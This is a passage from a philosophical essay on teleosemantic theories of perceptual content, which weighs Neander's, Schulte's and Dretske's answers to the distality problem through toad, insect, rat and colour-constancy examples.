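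The answer has to come from the restriction to causes that selection favoured the system for responding to. Toads benefited from catching worms, and a worm that had surfaced for some reason other than rain would have fed them just as well. This would be true even if rain had brought up every worm in their habitat. In Sober's terms, there was selection of responding to rain, but not selection for responding to it.

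Neander's remark about doing one thing by doing another does not show that the toad's detector has the function of responding to rain. She claims that when selection favours a system for achieving an end, it also favours the system for the means. It does not follow that selection favours the system for everything the means happens to involve. Toads did respond to rain by responding to worms, but responding to rain was never the end for which selection favoured the system.

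Food value is ruled out for a different reason. It never caused the cells to fire, and selection cannot favour a visual system for a sensitivity it never had, as the encyclopedia puts Neander's point about the similar case of the frog. A candidate for the content must therefore have caused the state, and responding to it must help to explain why selection favoured the system.

The worm's muscles are a harder case than the rain. They contribute to the firing by making the worm crawl, and they are also part of what nourishes the toad. They might therefore seem to meet both requirements, so that the rule would select them over the worm's visible shape and movement. Neander can reply that the two effects depend on different properties of the muscle. It moves the worm by contracting, but it feeds the toad by being digestible, and a limp piece of muscle would be just as nourishing. This reply would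 not be available if a single hidden property both caused the firing and accounted for the benefit.

### An insect that turns red

Schulte (2018) argues in *Perceiving the World Outside* that even Neander's theory, which he thinks may be the most sophisticated of its kind, does not solve the distality problem. In the thought experiment he uses against her rule, as Garson describes it, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads evolved to hunt these insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium in their diet.

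The potassium inside the insect makes its surface red, the surface reflects light of a certain kind, the light forms an image, and a cell in the toad's brain fires. The potassium is therefore a cause of the firing, and it also explains why responding to these insects was good for toads. It meets both requirements, so the toad's visual system has the function of producing the firing in response to potassium.

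The visual system also has the function of responding to the red surface. But the redness carries information about the potassium, but not the reverse, and responding to redness was useful because it was a means of responding to potassium. So under either version of the rule, the firing means that something rich in potassium is present, not that something red is.

This conflicts with Neander's view that the toad's perceptual states represent surface properties. Her earlier argument against "food" does not apply, because a worm's food value does not produce its shape, whereas the insect's potassium does produce its colour. She might reply that the toad is sensitive to potassium only by way of redness, but it is likewise sensitive to worms only by way of light. If indirect sensitivity does not count, the worm is ruled out and the retinal image is a candidate again.

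The result also depends on details that make no difference to the toad. Suppose the insect gets its potassium from a leaf, and another substance in the same leaf turns the insect red. The potassium then doesn't cause the redness, so it doesn't cause the firing and is no longer a candidate. The toads could still see the same colours, catch the same insects and absorb the same amount of potassium. It is hard to see why content should depend on which substance in the leaf coloured the insect, even though a teleosemantic theorist can accept that content depends on facts outside the animal.

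### Neander's options

As Garson sees it, Neander can either accept that perceptual states sometimes represent hidden properties or change her rule.

One attraction of accepting the hidden content is that a toad that snaps at an insect painted red has then misrepresented it as rich in potassium, and many people would like to count this as an error.

Neander has criticised Millikan's theory for assigning the wrong contents for the purposes of vision science. According to the encyclopedia, mainstream theories of vision hold that the visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents any deeper property that matters to survival. Neander objects that Millikan's theory sometimes assigns only the deeper property. But Neander's own rule does the same for the insect, since it assigns potassium instead of redness.

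She could look for a representation of redness at an earlier stage of the toad's visual processing. But if the toads' ability to detect red evolved only for hunting these insects, responding to redness was a means of responding to potassium at every stage, and no state in the chain would represent red. The visual system could represent redness only if the ability also evolved for another use, such as recognising mates.

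Neander's other option is to change the rule by stipulating that perceptual states represent only surface properties. This gives the right answer for the insect, but it assumes the result that the theory was meant to explain. The stipulation would also need adjusting for other senses. According to Schulte, her original rule arguably gives the wrong contents in real cases too, and smell is one of his examples. When an animal follows a scent to ripe fruit, the molecules in its nose come from the fruit, so the rule would tend to choose the fruit over the odour. Restricting the rule to surface properties does not clearly settle the matter, because an odour in the air is not the surface of anything.

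She also cannot simply reverse the rule and prefer the nearer cause. That would replace potassium with redness, but then redness with light, light with the image, and the image with signals in the optic nerve. The desired content lies in the middle of the chain, so a rule that always moves in one direction will miss it unless something else determines where to stop. Schulte's own theory relies on the way vision keeps track of stable properties such as size. It first excludes the near causes and only then prefers the more immediate of those that remain.

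### One insect with two properties, or two links in a chain?

Price calls this the "far-out" version of the distality problem because the unwanted candidate is too far from the perceiver rather than too close. Garson denies that it is a distality problem. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and they disagree only about whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium. Garson considers this the property problem, which a solution to the distality problem does not have to address. He still thinks Schulte has raised a serious difficulty for Neander.

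The disagreement arises because the example fits both descriptions. The redness and the potassium look like rival properties of a single thing because they belong to one insect, but they are also successive links in a causal chain, since the potassium causes the redness. The terminology is unsettled too. Artiga and Sebastián call their objection the "wrong distality attribution problem", partly because other writers use "distality problem" for something else. They concede that the contrast between a face and something that looks like a face may not be a difference in distance.

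The classification affects which of Neander's tools applies. If this is the property problem, she can set her distality rule aside and apply her causal test to the passing insect. The cell would still have fired if the insect had been red without containing potassium, but not if it had contained potassium without being red. By this counterfactual version of the test, the cell is responding to redness.

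Neander also allows an interventionist version, on which a property passes if some manipulation of it would change the firing. Feeding the insect potassium would turn it red and make the cell fire, so potassium passes too. The two versions gave the same result for the worm, but they seem to give different results here. Neander would have to prefer the counterfactual version, or require that the insect's colour stay fixed while we change its potassium.

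A small change to the example suggests that classifying it as the property problem does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the insect stays green but stains the leaf beneath it red when it is full of potassium. Toads evolve to snap at red patches on leaves because the insects on them contain potassium. The two candidates, the patch and the insect, are now different objects, so by Garson's criterion the distality problem has returned. Neander's rule implies that the toad represents the potassium-rich insect rather than the red patch, even if the toad cannot see the green insect against the leaf. Someone who thought that the toad saw only redness in the original case has as much reason to think so here.

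## Size constancy in the toad: Schulte's theory and Dretske's alternative

Neander's rule is to compare the links of a causal chain in pairs and keep the more distant one. Schulte instead starts from the fact that the chain's nearer links vary from one meal to the next while the kind of object at the far end stays the same.

In an example of Schulte's that Balthazar quotes, an elongated object 1 cm high passes a toad. The object's image on the toad's retina is 2 degrees high when the object is some way off and 32 degrees high when it is very close, and the toad's T5(2) cells fire both times. These angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. At 29 cm, a 32-degree image would come from an object 16 cm high, which a toad would be more likely to flee than to hunt. The height of the image alone therefore doesn't determine the object's size.

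The figures are a little idealised, because an image 32 degrees high would not fit into the 25-degree area that a single T5(2) cell covers. The example works better for the whole group of cells that control hunting. The argument does not depend on the exact angles.

Psychologists call this stability size constancy. A constancy mechanism is a perceptual mechanism whose output stays the same as long as a property of the object does, even though the stimulation varies. Human vision has several. Garson mentions a tennis ball, which seems to keep its size as it flies towards you, and a sheet of paper, which looks white both in daylight and in a dim room. Hearing has constancies too. Adams and Maher point out in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that music from a loudspeaker at a fixed setting seems to keep its volume as you walk towards it.

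Any such mechanism has to deal with images that many different objects could have produced. On the standard view in vision science, which Adams and Maher summarise, the mechanism automatically favours likely causes over unlikely ones, without any reasoning by the perceiver. For instance, tables that change shape as you walk round them are very rare, so the visual system treats a table's changing images as views of one rigid shape.

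### The three conditions

Schulte keeps Neander's response functions but replaces her rule with three conditions:

1. **Constancy:** a constancy mechanism produces the state.
2. **Naturalness:** the state represents the most natural of its normal causes, where a cause is more natural the less disjunctive it is.
3. **Immediacy:** if several normal causes are equally natural, the state represents the one nearest to it in the causal chain.

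A normal cause is a triggering cause of the type that operated in the past episodes that gave the system its function. For the toad, these are the occasions when its ancestors saw, caught and ate something small and crawling. Some of the prey were closer than others, so the height of the retinal image varied, but every episode involved a small elongated object moving along its long axis. Schulte infers that the toad's visual system has the function of making T5(2) cells fire in response to such objects, rather than to any particular pattern on the retina. This inference relies on what Balthazar calls the Breadth Requirement, the principle that a state is a normal cause only if it was present in every episode that conferred the function.

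This argument excludes each individual retinal pattern, but not the disjunction of all the patterns that ever led an ancestral toad to a meal (pattern 1, or pattern 2, or pattern 3, and so on). Every such meal involved one of these patterns, so the disjunction meets the Breadth Requirement just as the object does. The naturalness condition is meant to exclude it. That condition is comparative, so the winning candidate can be slightly disjunctive. Even if "wormy" covers two shapes, as Collier's description suggests, it is far less disjunctive than a list of thousands of patterns.

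The immediacy condition rules out candidates that are too far away. In the imaginary case where potassium turns the insect red, both the redness and the potassium were present whenever a toad benefited, and neither is a list. The redness is nearer, so the condition excludes the potassium.

| Candidate for what the toad represents | Present in every past success? | A single property and not a list? | Nearest of those that remain? |
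|---|---|---|---|
| A red image 2 degrees high | No | | |
| One or another of many red images | Yes | No | |
| Potassium in the insect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Redness of the insect | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The naturalness condition has to apply before the immediacy condition. Otherwise, the immediacy condition would select the list of images, which is nearer to the brain than the insect is.

One group of near candidates seems to meet all three conditions. After the toad's brain has corrected for distance, some set of nerve cells earlier in the causal chain than the T5(2) cells may fire in much the same way on every occasion. Their firing would be a normal cause, would not be a list, and would be closer to the T5(2) cells than anything outside the toad. Schulte's formulation of Neander's theory, as Balthazar gives it, rules these cells out because it allows only external states as contents. That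 restriction seems reasonable for a theory of perception, but it is a stipulation and does not follow from size constancy.

Schulte's theory allows toads to be wrong about size. Suppose an experimenter deceives a toad about distance, perhaps with mirrors, so that its T5(2) cells fire at a strip 16 cm high and 29 cm away. A small nearby object would have produced the same kind of image. If the firing meant only that some image on the list was present, it would be correct. On Schulte's theory it is a mistake, because the strip is not small.

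### A past without variation

The argument works only if the stimulation actually varied in the toad's past. Balthazar shows this by imagining a species that has a constancy mechanism but whose ancestors never had occasion to use it. To adapt his case to size, suppose that ancestral toads caught all their prey at the mouth of a burrow, exactly 5 cm away. Every 1 cm object would have produced an image about 11 degrees high. The object and that image would both have been present in every successful episode, and both would be normal causes. Since neither is a list, the image would apparently be the one that meets the immediacy condition.

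The burrow toads could have the same brains as real toads, and their cells would respond properly to prey at other distances if any appeared. But no such prey appeared while selection was giving the system its function. Balthazar considers this a minor complaint that Schulte could answer by amending the theory or accepting the result. Accepting it seems tolerable, since teleosemantic theorists already hold that identical brains with different histories can differ in content. The problem does not affect real toads, which have always caught prey at many distances.

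### Burge's reason for requiring constancy

Schulte was interested in constancy before he applied it to distality. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that a sensory state is a perceptual representation if and only if it is an exercise of a constancy mechanism. He also objected that teleosemantic theories attribute representations to plants and bacteria, which explains nothing about them. In *Perceptual representations* (2015), Schulte replied by combining Burge's constancy requirement with a producer-based teleosemantic theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the resulting theory holds that sensory representations require a producer with a constancy mechanism, and that all other representations depend on the existence of sensory ones. A bacterium without constancy mechanisms would then represent nothing.

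Adams and Maher deny that constancy is enough for representation. They think the operation of a constancy mechanism is too similar to a simpler sensory response for only one of them to represent something. This is a problem for anyone who uses constancy to say where representation begins. It is less of a problem for the distality argument, which starts with a state that all parties already regard as a representation and uses the variation in stimuli to decide which of its causes it represents.

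Schulte's theory depends on what counts as constancy. A state can stay the same through changes in stimulation because the system is too coarse to register them, and that alone would not make the state about an object. In the *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, which accompany the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, Schulte concedes that his 2015 analysis of constancy mechanisms was "rather sketchy". He published a fuller one in 2021.

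### Dretske's argument from several routes

In his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, Dretske had already used the variety of stimuli to argue for distal content. He had discussed constancy mechanisms in 1981, before he adopted teleosemantics, but by 1986 he relied on the more general idea that an animal may detect the same object in several ways, either through different senses or through different signs available to one sense.

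Garson explains the proposal with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Either the sight of the snake or its rattle is enough to put the rat's brain into a state R. To see why Dretske thought this helped, we need his strict notion of indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R indicates C only if C is the case and the probability of C, given R, is one, provided that certain background conditions hold. Suppose, with invented figures, that only rattlesnakes set off R, and that they do so by sight 70 per cent of the time and by sound the other 30 per cent. Then:

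- Pr(snake | R) = 1
- Pr(snake-shaped image | R) = 0.7
- Pr(rattling sound | R) = 0.3

R indicates the snake but neither the image nor the sound. In an animal with only one route, the image would be present whenever R occurred, so R would indicate the image too.

Dretske saw that R still indicates a disjunction, that there is either a snake-shaped image or a rattling sound, because Pr(image or sound | R) is also one. His solution was to consider animals that can learn. Suppose the rat comes to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, and the smell begins to trigger R. Now R sometimes occurs with neither the image nor the sound, so Pr(image or sound | R) is less than one. We could add the smell to the disjunction, but the rat might later learn more signs. R indicates the snake throughout this learning, but no finite list of stimuli stays correct.

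An obvious objection is that a finite list correctly gives the state's content at each moment, and Dretske's argument gives no reason why that content should stay the same over time. Garson thinks that Dretske put this badly and that the list is never the content, even for one rat at one moment. Content follows function, and the mechanism common to the species has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli the rat's capacity for association recruits, not in response to a particular list.

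This repair may concede too much. "A stimulus that the capacity for association has recruited" describes something at the rat's eyes, ears or nose, not a snake. The description is not a finite list, and it stays correct however much the rat learns, so it passes both of Dretske's tests. If it gave the content of R, a rat that had wrongly learned to associate snakes with the smell of sage would make no mistake when that smell triggered R. Garson could answer that selection favoured recruiting stimuli because they were signs of snakes. This is plausible, but it explains the nearer function by the more distant one, as Neander's rule does, so learning would no longer solve the problem by itself. Slater also concludes, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, that Dretske's appeal to learning and to meaning that stays constant over time does not allow for misrepresentation.

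A more familiar complaint is that if determinate content requires learning, innate perceptual systems seem unable to misrepresent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske appears to have dropped the learning requirement in 1988 as a general condition on content, while still holding that some form of learning is necessary for content that explains behaviour. Dropping it reopens the question of how innate systems can represent distant things.

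### Did Schulte restrict Dretske's idea without a reason?

Garson recommends adding Dretske's 1986 solution to Neander's theory instead of Schulte's. He points out that a constancy mechanism is one way of converting many stimuli into a single inner state, and that the standard examples all belong to a single sense. Dretske's proposal also covers the rat, whose state depends on sight, hearing and eventually smell. Schulte's argument for requiring constancy is the same one Dretske gave for the general idea, so the extra requirement needs a further argument. Garson compares this to someone arguing that knowledge requires true belief, and someone else insisting on justified true belief for exactly the same reasons.

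This is a correct criticism of the argument about normal causes. Ancestral rats found some snakes by sight and others by sound, so neither stimulus was present in every successful episode. The reasoning that excludes the toad's 2-degree image also excludes the rattle, because it applies whether the varying stimuli belong to one sense or several.

Garson anticipates the reply that Schulte's theory is only about sensory perception, and so need not cover states that combine the senses. He answers that generality is a virtue in a philosophical theory. For example, if a small change to an account of biological functions let it also explain the functions of artefacts, the broader account would be better because it would reveal what the two kinds of function have in common.

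Garson's preference for generality does not clearly favour Dretske, however, because each theory covers some cases that the other does not. The idea that many stimuli lead to one state is more general than constancy, but Dretske also requires an open-ended ability to learn, to rule out the list of stimuli as what the state represents. His combined proposal covers the rat that uses several senses, but not an animal that has excellent size constancy and cannot learn new signs.

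Schulte can also draw an argument from Burge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a plant that closes its flowers in response to a change in either temperature or light. If both changes are signs of nightfall, the plant converts two stimuli into one state, and the argument from several routes suggests that the state is about nightfall. Anyone who agrees with Burge that plants represent nothing has a reason to require something more than two triggers, and constancy is a natural candidate. But this is a reason to deny that the plant has representations at all, and it does not show that constancy is necessary for a representation to be about something distant.

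### Is the naturalness condition ad hoc?

Garson thinks the naturalness condition gives the right result but does not follow from any deeper principle about content. Schulte's theory yields an unwanted list of images, so Schulte adds a condition that forbids lists. Dretske observed that some animals can learn new signs and argued, without adding a new principle to his theory, that the problem does not arise for them.

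There are two ways to support the condition further. One is Neander's claim that a disjunctive property causes nothing. When a toad's T5(2) cells fire, a particular image causes the firing, and "image 1 or image 2 or image 3" is not a further cause. If that is right, the disjunction is not a normal cause, and the theory excludes it without an extra condition. Neander already needs this claim to exclude "wormy or a four-sided triangle".

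The other way is to ask what the images on the list have in common. Their heights range from 2 to 32 degrees, and they fall on different parts of the retina. They belong together only because small crawling objects produced all of them, which is why responding to each was useful to the toad. The objects therefore explain why these images are on the list, not the other way around.

This second defence is attractive, but it conflicts with the immediacy condition. Potassium explains why the imaginary insects are red and why catching red ones was worthwhile, so if we prefer whatever explains the other candidates, we should prefer potassium to redness. Schulte would then be using explanatory power to move outwards from the retina but ignoring it once he reached the insect's surface. The first defence avoids this conflict, because potassium and redness are both genuine causes and Schulte can use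 the immediacy condition to choose between them. But it gives no reason to choose the nearer cause, apart from the view, which Schulte shares with Neander, that perception represents surface properties.

Garson's complaint therefore has some force against the conditions as a set, though the naturalness condition may be the easier to defend. Balthazar objects instead that some constancy mechanisms respond to a single property of the incoming light that is not obviously less natural than the object's colour.

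### Schulte's case against the alternative

In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replied that Garson's criticisms miss their target. He also argued that the Dretskean alternative is not viable because it faces two fundamental problems, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions.

Dretske's argument requires perceptual systems to have an open-ended ability to learn. Whether they have it is an empirical question, and the evidence about toads is not encouraging. Ewert's toads did not have to learn their preference for the worm shape, and the learning he did observe made them less selective. Dretske's argument would need toads to acquire new signs of a worm, so that sounds, smells or other stimuli came to trigger the same T5(2) cells.

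Human perception raises the same doubt. If a bell always rang just before a tennis ball came into view, you would learn to expect a ball when you heard the bell, but you would not see a ball of a certain size. Learning seems to connect the bell to a belief or an expectation without making it a trigger for the visual state. If most perceptual states are like this, Dretske's alternative gives them no determinate distal content, even though these are the states informational teleosemantics sets out to explain.

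Learning also poses a problem for the claim that content follows function, because it can create new functions. The rat's brain has no function of producing R in response to the smell until the rat learns about the smell, but arguably has one afterwards. Garson can't easily deny this, since he holds that a process that retains some items and discards others can count as selection, and learning retains the connection between the smell and R because it proved useful. The rat then has a function that covers sight, sound and smell, and that expands each time the rat learns a new cue. If R's content followed these functions, it would change each time as well.

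Garson could reply that content depends only on the function of the inherited mechanism, which stays the same. He would then have to explain why the learned functions do not count, even though he and Dretske introduced learning because they thought it affected content. Schulte's theory avoids this difficulty with the toad, because the constancy mechanism and its varied stimuli were both in place throughout the period of selection. Schulte's theory is therefore the better of the two for the toad, although Garson is right that its central argument does not depend on constancy as such.

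### Animals with a single route

An animal can have many routes to an object through a single sense. A toad that hunts by sight, for example, has one route for each type of image its prey can produce. The difficult cases are animals in which a single type of stimulus always comes between the object and the inner state. Garson's examples are a bacterium that navigates with an internal magnet and a worm with a patch of light-sensitive cells under its skin.

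Dretske held in 1986 that such creatures have "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation". Suppose the worm burrows whenever light reaches its skin, and that burrowing protected its ancestors from drying out in the sun. If someone shines a torch on it at night, it burrows. We could say that it has wrongly registered daylight or correctly registered light on its skin. The worm's evolutionary history supports both descriptions equally well.

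Schulte's theory denies that the worm has a perceptual representation, because no constancy mechanism produces its inner state. Without the constancy requirement, his other conditions would give that state a determinate content of the wrong kind, namely the light on the worm's skin. That light was present on every occasion that mattered, it is a single thing rather than a list of alternatives, and it is nearer than the sun, so the immediacy condition would select it. The constancy condition therefore also prevents simple organisms from counting as perceivers of their own surfaces.

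Whether this is the right result depends partly on what the notion of representation is for. Some teleosemantic theorists welcome representations in very simple organisms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Artiga's argument that describing these organisms as having representations is valuable. It also describes Patrick Butlin's proposal that a sensory state without constancy can still represent something if the system that uses it has one process for generating behaviour and another for coordinating that behaviour with conditions in the environment.

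A mutation might let the worm compare the light on its skin with the average over the past hour, so that it responds in the same way to the shade of a stone on bright days and dull ones. Its response would then track the shade while the stimulation varied, which is a primitive form of constancy. If selection preserved the mutation for that reason, then on Schulte's theory the worm's descendants would represent shade, although the worm had represented nothing before the mutation. Adams and Maher would doubt that so small a change could mark the beginning of representation.

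## Two surfaces under changing light: an objection to the constancy theory

The mutant worm compares the present light on its skin with the recent average there. Whenever its inner state occurs, the present light is well below that average, and this is a single proximal property even though the light itself varies. Balthazar argues that constancy mechanisms commonly work by detecting a stable property of the stimulation like this one. Schulte's argument requires the distal object to be the only cause common to all past successes, but if Balthazar is right, a proximal property is often common to them too.

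### The brightest region

Balthazar's example has two flat surfaces, A and B, which lie side by side and fill a perceiver's whole field of view. A is white and has a reflectance of 1, meaning that it reflects all the light that falls on it. B is middle grey and has a reflectance of 0.5. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the reflectance and on the illumination, the amount of light falling on the surface:

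light received = reflectance × illumination

In normal daylight, an illumination of 6 in these arbitrary units, the eye receives 6 from A and 3 from B. If the illumination halves to 3, the eye receives 3 from A and 1.5 from B.

The eye receives only the product, so the visual system has one known quantity and two unknown ones. In this example, the same amount of light, 3, comes first from a middle-grey surface in daylight and then from a white surface in dimmer light. A perceiver whose visual states depended only on the amount of light would see A change from white to middle grey as the light faded.

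According to an early hypothesis about colour constancy, the visual system treats the brightest region in view as white and scales every other region to it. We can write its output for a region as

estimated reflectance = light from the region ÷ light from the brightest region

In daylight this gives 6/6 = 1 for A and 3/6 = 0.5 for B. In the dimmer light it gives 3/3 = 1 for A and 1.5/3 = 0.5 for B. The outputs are the same in both lights, and they are correct.

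Let W be the state that this mechanism produces for a region when the estimate is 1. The light from A was 6 on one occasion and 3 on the other, which is the variation that Schulte relies on. But A was the brightest region on both occasions, and being the brightest region is a property of the incoming light. The mechanism produces W only when this property is present.

Suppose W helped the perceiver's ancestors because it occurred when they were looking at white surfaces. Each time, there was a white surface in front of them and a brightest region in the light reaching their eyes. Both causes therefore meet the Breadth Requirement. Balthazar concludes that responding to the proximal property is as much a function of the visual system as responding to the distal one.

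### When the light is uneven

If the light falls unevenly, a surface can have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose the white surface, A, is in shadow with an illumination of 3, and the grey surface, B, is in bright light with an illumination of 9. The eye receives 3 from A and 4.5 from B. B is the brightest region, so the mechanism produces W for B. Its estimate for A is 3/4.5, or about 0.67, which is a light grey.

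Balthazar's dissertation, *Color Constancy in Philosophy and Science* (2019), where he first developed the objection, contains another illusion, with two grey surfaces in ordinary daylight. The last row of the table gives this case in the same units as the others.

| Scene | Reflectance of A and B | Illumination of A and B | Light received from A and B | Output for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
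| Daylight | 1 and 0.5 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | White and middle grey |
| Dimmer light | 1 and 0.5 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | White and middle grey |
| Uneven light | 1 and 0.5 | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | Light grey and white |
| Two greys in daylight | 0.5 and 0.25 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 1.5 | White and middle grey |

The two greys send the eye exactly the same light as the original surfaces did in dimmer conditions, so the constancy mechanism cannot treat the two scenes differently. A perceiver without this mechanism could see the greys correctly, at least in daylight. Balthazar calls this the cost of constancy, because a mechanism that prevents one illusion causes another.

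The uneven scene also helps identify which property causes the mechanism's response. In the dissertation, Balthazar uses Neander's counterfactual test to show that the mechanism responds to a region's being the brightest and not to its absolute amount of light. The first half of the test is met because W still occurs when the amounts change and A stays the brightest. The second half concerns a case in which all the amounts stay the same but A is not the brightest. That case is impossible, so he can say only that the condition holds vacuously. His own numbers provide a better comparison. The eye receives 3 from A in both the dimmer scene and the uneven one, but the mechanism produces W for A only in the dimmer scene, where A is the brightest region.

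In the uneven scene, W follows the proximal property and not the colour of the surface. Whenever misleading light causes a perceptual error, the perceiver's state follows the light rather than the object, so this alone does not show that W represents the proximal property. Someone who thinks that W represents white surfaces can say that W misrepresents the surface here. Mohan Matthen calls such cases "normal misperception". *Objectivism and the Evolutionary Value of Colour Vision* explains that the visual system is not malfunctioning in these cases, but fails to perform its function because its information is limited.

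But we can describe the case this way only if we already have a reason to think that W represents white surfaces. If W means only that a region is the brightest in view, there is no error in the uneven scene, or in any other scene where the mechanism works as usual.

### The chemistry of colour

Schulte's immediacy condition cannot help here, because the light is nearer than the surface. He therefore has to rely on the naturalness condition, which works only if whiteness is more natural than being the brightest region.

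It was easy to say why the object was more natural than a list of thousands of retinal images. It is harder when the proximal candidate is being the brightest region, which is not a list. Someone might still think this property is less natural than a surface's colour because it is relational, since a region is the brightest only by comparison with others. Balthazar answers that relations can be as natural as anything else. Metaphysicians often give distances in space and time as examples of perfectly natural relations.

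He then replies that even if relational properties are less natural, the physical causes of colour are relational too. Many objects have their colours because electrons just below the surface absorb part of the light. Photons of visible light have energies between about 1.77 and 3.1 electronvolts. An electron absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's present level and a vacant higher one.

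In Balthazar's simplified case, an object's atoms have vacant levels 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts above their outer electrons. When white light strikes the object, the electrons absorb photons of about those energies, and the rest of the light travels on to the eye. An electron with 2 electronvolts of energy absorbs visible light if there is a vacant level 2 electronvolts higher, but not if the only vacant level is 4 electronvolts higher. The relevant property is therefore a difference between two energies rather than the electron's own energy, just as being the brightest region depends on relative amounts of light.

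Schulte could say that the distal property is reflectance, a surface's disposition to reflect a certain share of the light, and not the electrons responsible for it. Balthazar replies that many different physical arrangements can produce the same kind of disposition, including gaps between electron levels, vibrations in chemical bonds, and tiny structures that make light waves interfere with one another. Fragility is similar, because a vase and a biscuit may break easily for different reasons. Some philosophers, including Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis, regard such properties as relatively unnatural because they are connected with a disjunction of underlying bases. Fodor and others disagree. Balthazar infers that we have no good reason to rank reflectance above the property of the light.

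The argument from chemistry is the weakest part of his case. The relation between an electron and a vacant level holds inside the surface, just as a tile is square because of how its own sides are related, whether or not there is another tile. But being the brightest region depends on something else, since A can lose this property without changing if B moves into stronger light. Absorption also explains why a surface is red better than it explains why one is white, because white surfaces absorb very little visible light. And if having many physical bases makes a property disjunctive, being the brightest region is disjunctive too, since a region can have this property with an amount of 6 beside 3 or 3 beside 1.5.

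But Balthazar's objection doesn't need the chemistry. It only requires that the light and the surface be equally natural. For Schulte, being natural means being non-disjunctive, and being the brightest region is not obviously disjunctive. Equal naturalness would also be a worse problem for Schulte than Balthazar claims. Balthazar concludes that the content of W is indeterminate between the light and the surface, but if the two are equally natural, Schulte's preference for the nearer cause applies, and W determinately represents the brightest region.

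### What Schulte could answer

One could reply that a perceiver with such a crude mechanism represents nothing. Balthazar thinks it does represent something, but he does not insist on this, because models of more sophisticated mechanisms also estimate colour from some complex feature of the stimulation. He suspects that human vision is similar, and cites Edward Adelson's picture of a checkerboard with a shadow across it. One of the shadowed squares looks lighter than its printed grey, a correction that would be right for a real checkerboard in a real shadow. Balthazar adds that even an imaginary perceiver would be a counterexample, since Neander and Schulte are trying to say what representation consists in.

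It is also unclear how much constancy Schulte could demand. A straight stick partly in water looks bent from most angles, because human vision has no mechanism that corrects for the bending of light at the water's surface. The experience still seems to represent a definite shape. As Balthazar acknowledges, Schulte could reply that many other constancy mechanisms contribute to the experience. But then anyone defending a theory of this kind has to say how many are enough.

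Another answer is that colour is a poor test case. Thompson, in *Colour vision, evolution, and perceptual content*, denies that the colour vision of different animals converges on detecting any single type of environmental property. If we do not know what colour vision is for, an example about white surfaces may mislead us. But the objection applies to size too. To respond in the same way to an object far away and close up, the toad's visual system has to combine the height of the image with some cue to distance. If that cue is in the incoming light, such as a difference between what reaches the two eyes, then a certain relation between height and cue is present at both distances, and this relation is a proximal property in Schulte's own example.

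The best answer is that the argument might not work for a more realistic mechanism. Balthazar says that it would still work if we replaced the simple mechanism with a much more complicated one, but the simple mechanism responds to a simple property, being the brightest region. A mechanism that also used average brightness, the edges of shadows and the arrangement of surfaces would respond to some elaborate condition on the signals from thousands of receptors. The only brief description of this condition might be "the sort of light that white surfaces usually produce". In that case, we would again have a list whose members belong together only because of the distal object, and the naturalness condition would exclude it.

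This answer does not fully solve the problem. A complicated formula can still define a single quantity, so complexity alone doesn't make a property disjunctive. The answer would also give distal content to animals with complicated constancy mechanisms and proximal content to those with simple ones. Schulte might accept that, but then constancy alone would not be enough for distal content.

The Breadth Requirement could also cause him trouble from the other direction. Rubner (2023), in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, discusses experiments in which people rotated a line until it seemed to continue one arm of an angle. Their settings indicate that people see a 30-degree angle as one of about 33 degrees. If so, 33-degree angles are not what normally causes the state that represents 33 degrees. The same could easily happen with colour. The brightest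 surface in view was presumably often a very pale grey, and treating it as white would not have harmed the perceiver's ancestors. The brightest region would then have been present in all of the successful episodes, but white surfaces in only some of them.

Rubner proposes that a state can represent a property if its normal correlate is close enough to that property. This would make white surfaces a candidate again, but it would not exclude the brightest region, which qualifies without this relaxed condition.

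Schulte could instead say that responding to the brightest region was useful only as a means of responding to white surfaces. This seems true, and it favours the surface. But it is also Neander's rule, which Schulte rejected because it selects the potassium inside an insect rather than the insect's redness.

### Constancy that nobody's ancestors used

Balthazar also objects that Schulte's argument requires the stimulation to have varied during selection. This objection applies to colour as well as to the burrow toads' size constancy. Suppose some perceivers have the brightest-is-white mechanism, but their ancestors always lived at an illumination of 6.

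Each time W helped these ancestors, they were looking at a white surface and receiving exactly 6 units of light from it. Much later the illumination falls to 3, and the mechanism produces W for the same surface. No one has exercised the capacity for constancy before, so it cannot help explain why selection favoured the system. If W represents 6 units of light, it is now false, even though the constancy mechanism has worked. Balthazar assumes the function does not change in the new conditions. If selection went on preserving the mechanism because it worked in changing light, the later successes could give it a new function.

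Neander's causal test makes this problem less serious. Even at a constant illumination of 6, the mechanism was responding to A's being the brightest region and not to the amount of light, since it would also have produced W at an illumination of 3. The test therefore rules out "6 units of light" even if the illumination never varied in the past. It does not rule out "the brightest region", and a history of daily changes in illumination would not either.

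## The magnetic bacterium and the hungry frog: content fixed by the user of the signal

Neander, Schulte and Dretske all look for a state's content among its causes, and each needs a further principle to exclude the causes nearest the brain. Ruth Millikan looks instead at what happens after the state occurs, and asks what conditions the mechanism that uses the state needs in order to do its job. A retinal image doesn't feed the frog, so her theory makes it a poor candidate for the content without a further principle. Her theory faces other difficulties, because a meal depends on many things besides the fly.

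### A compass in a bacterium

Some marine bacteria cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims the way its magnets point reaches the sediment on the sea floor, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacterium, it swims up into oxygen-rich water and dies.

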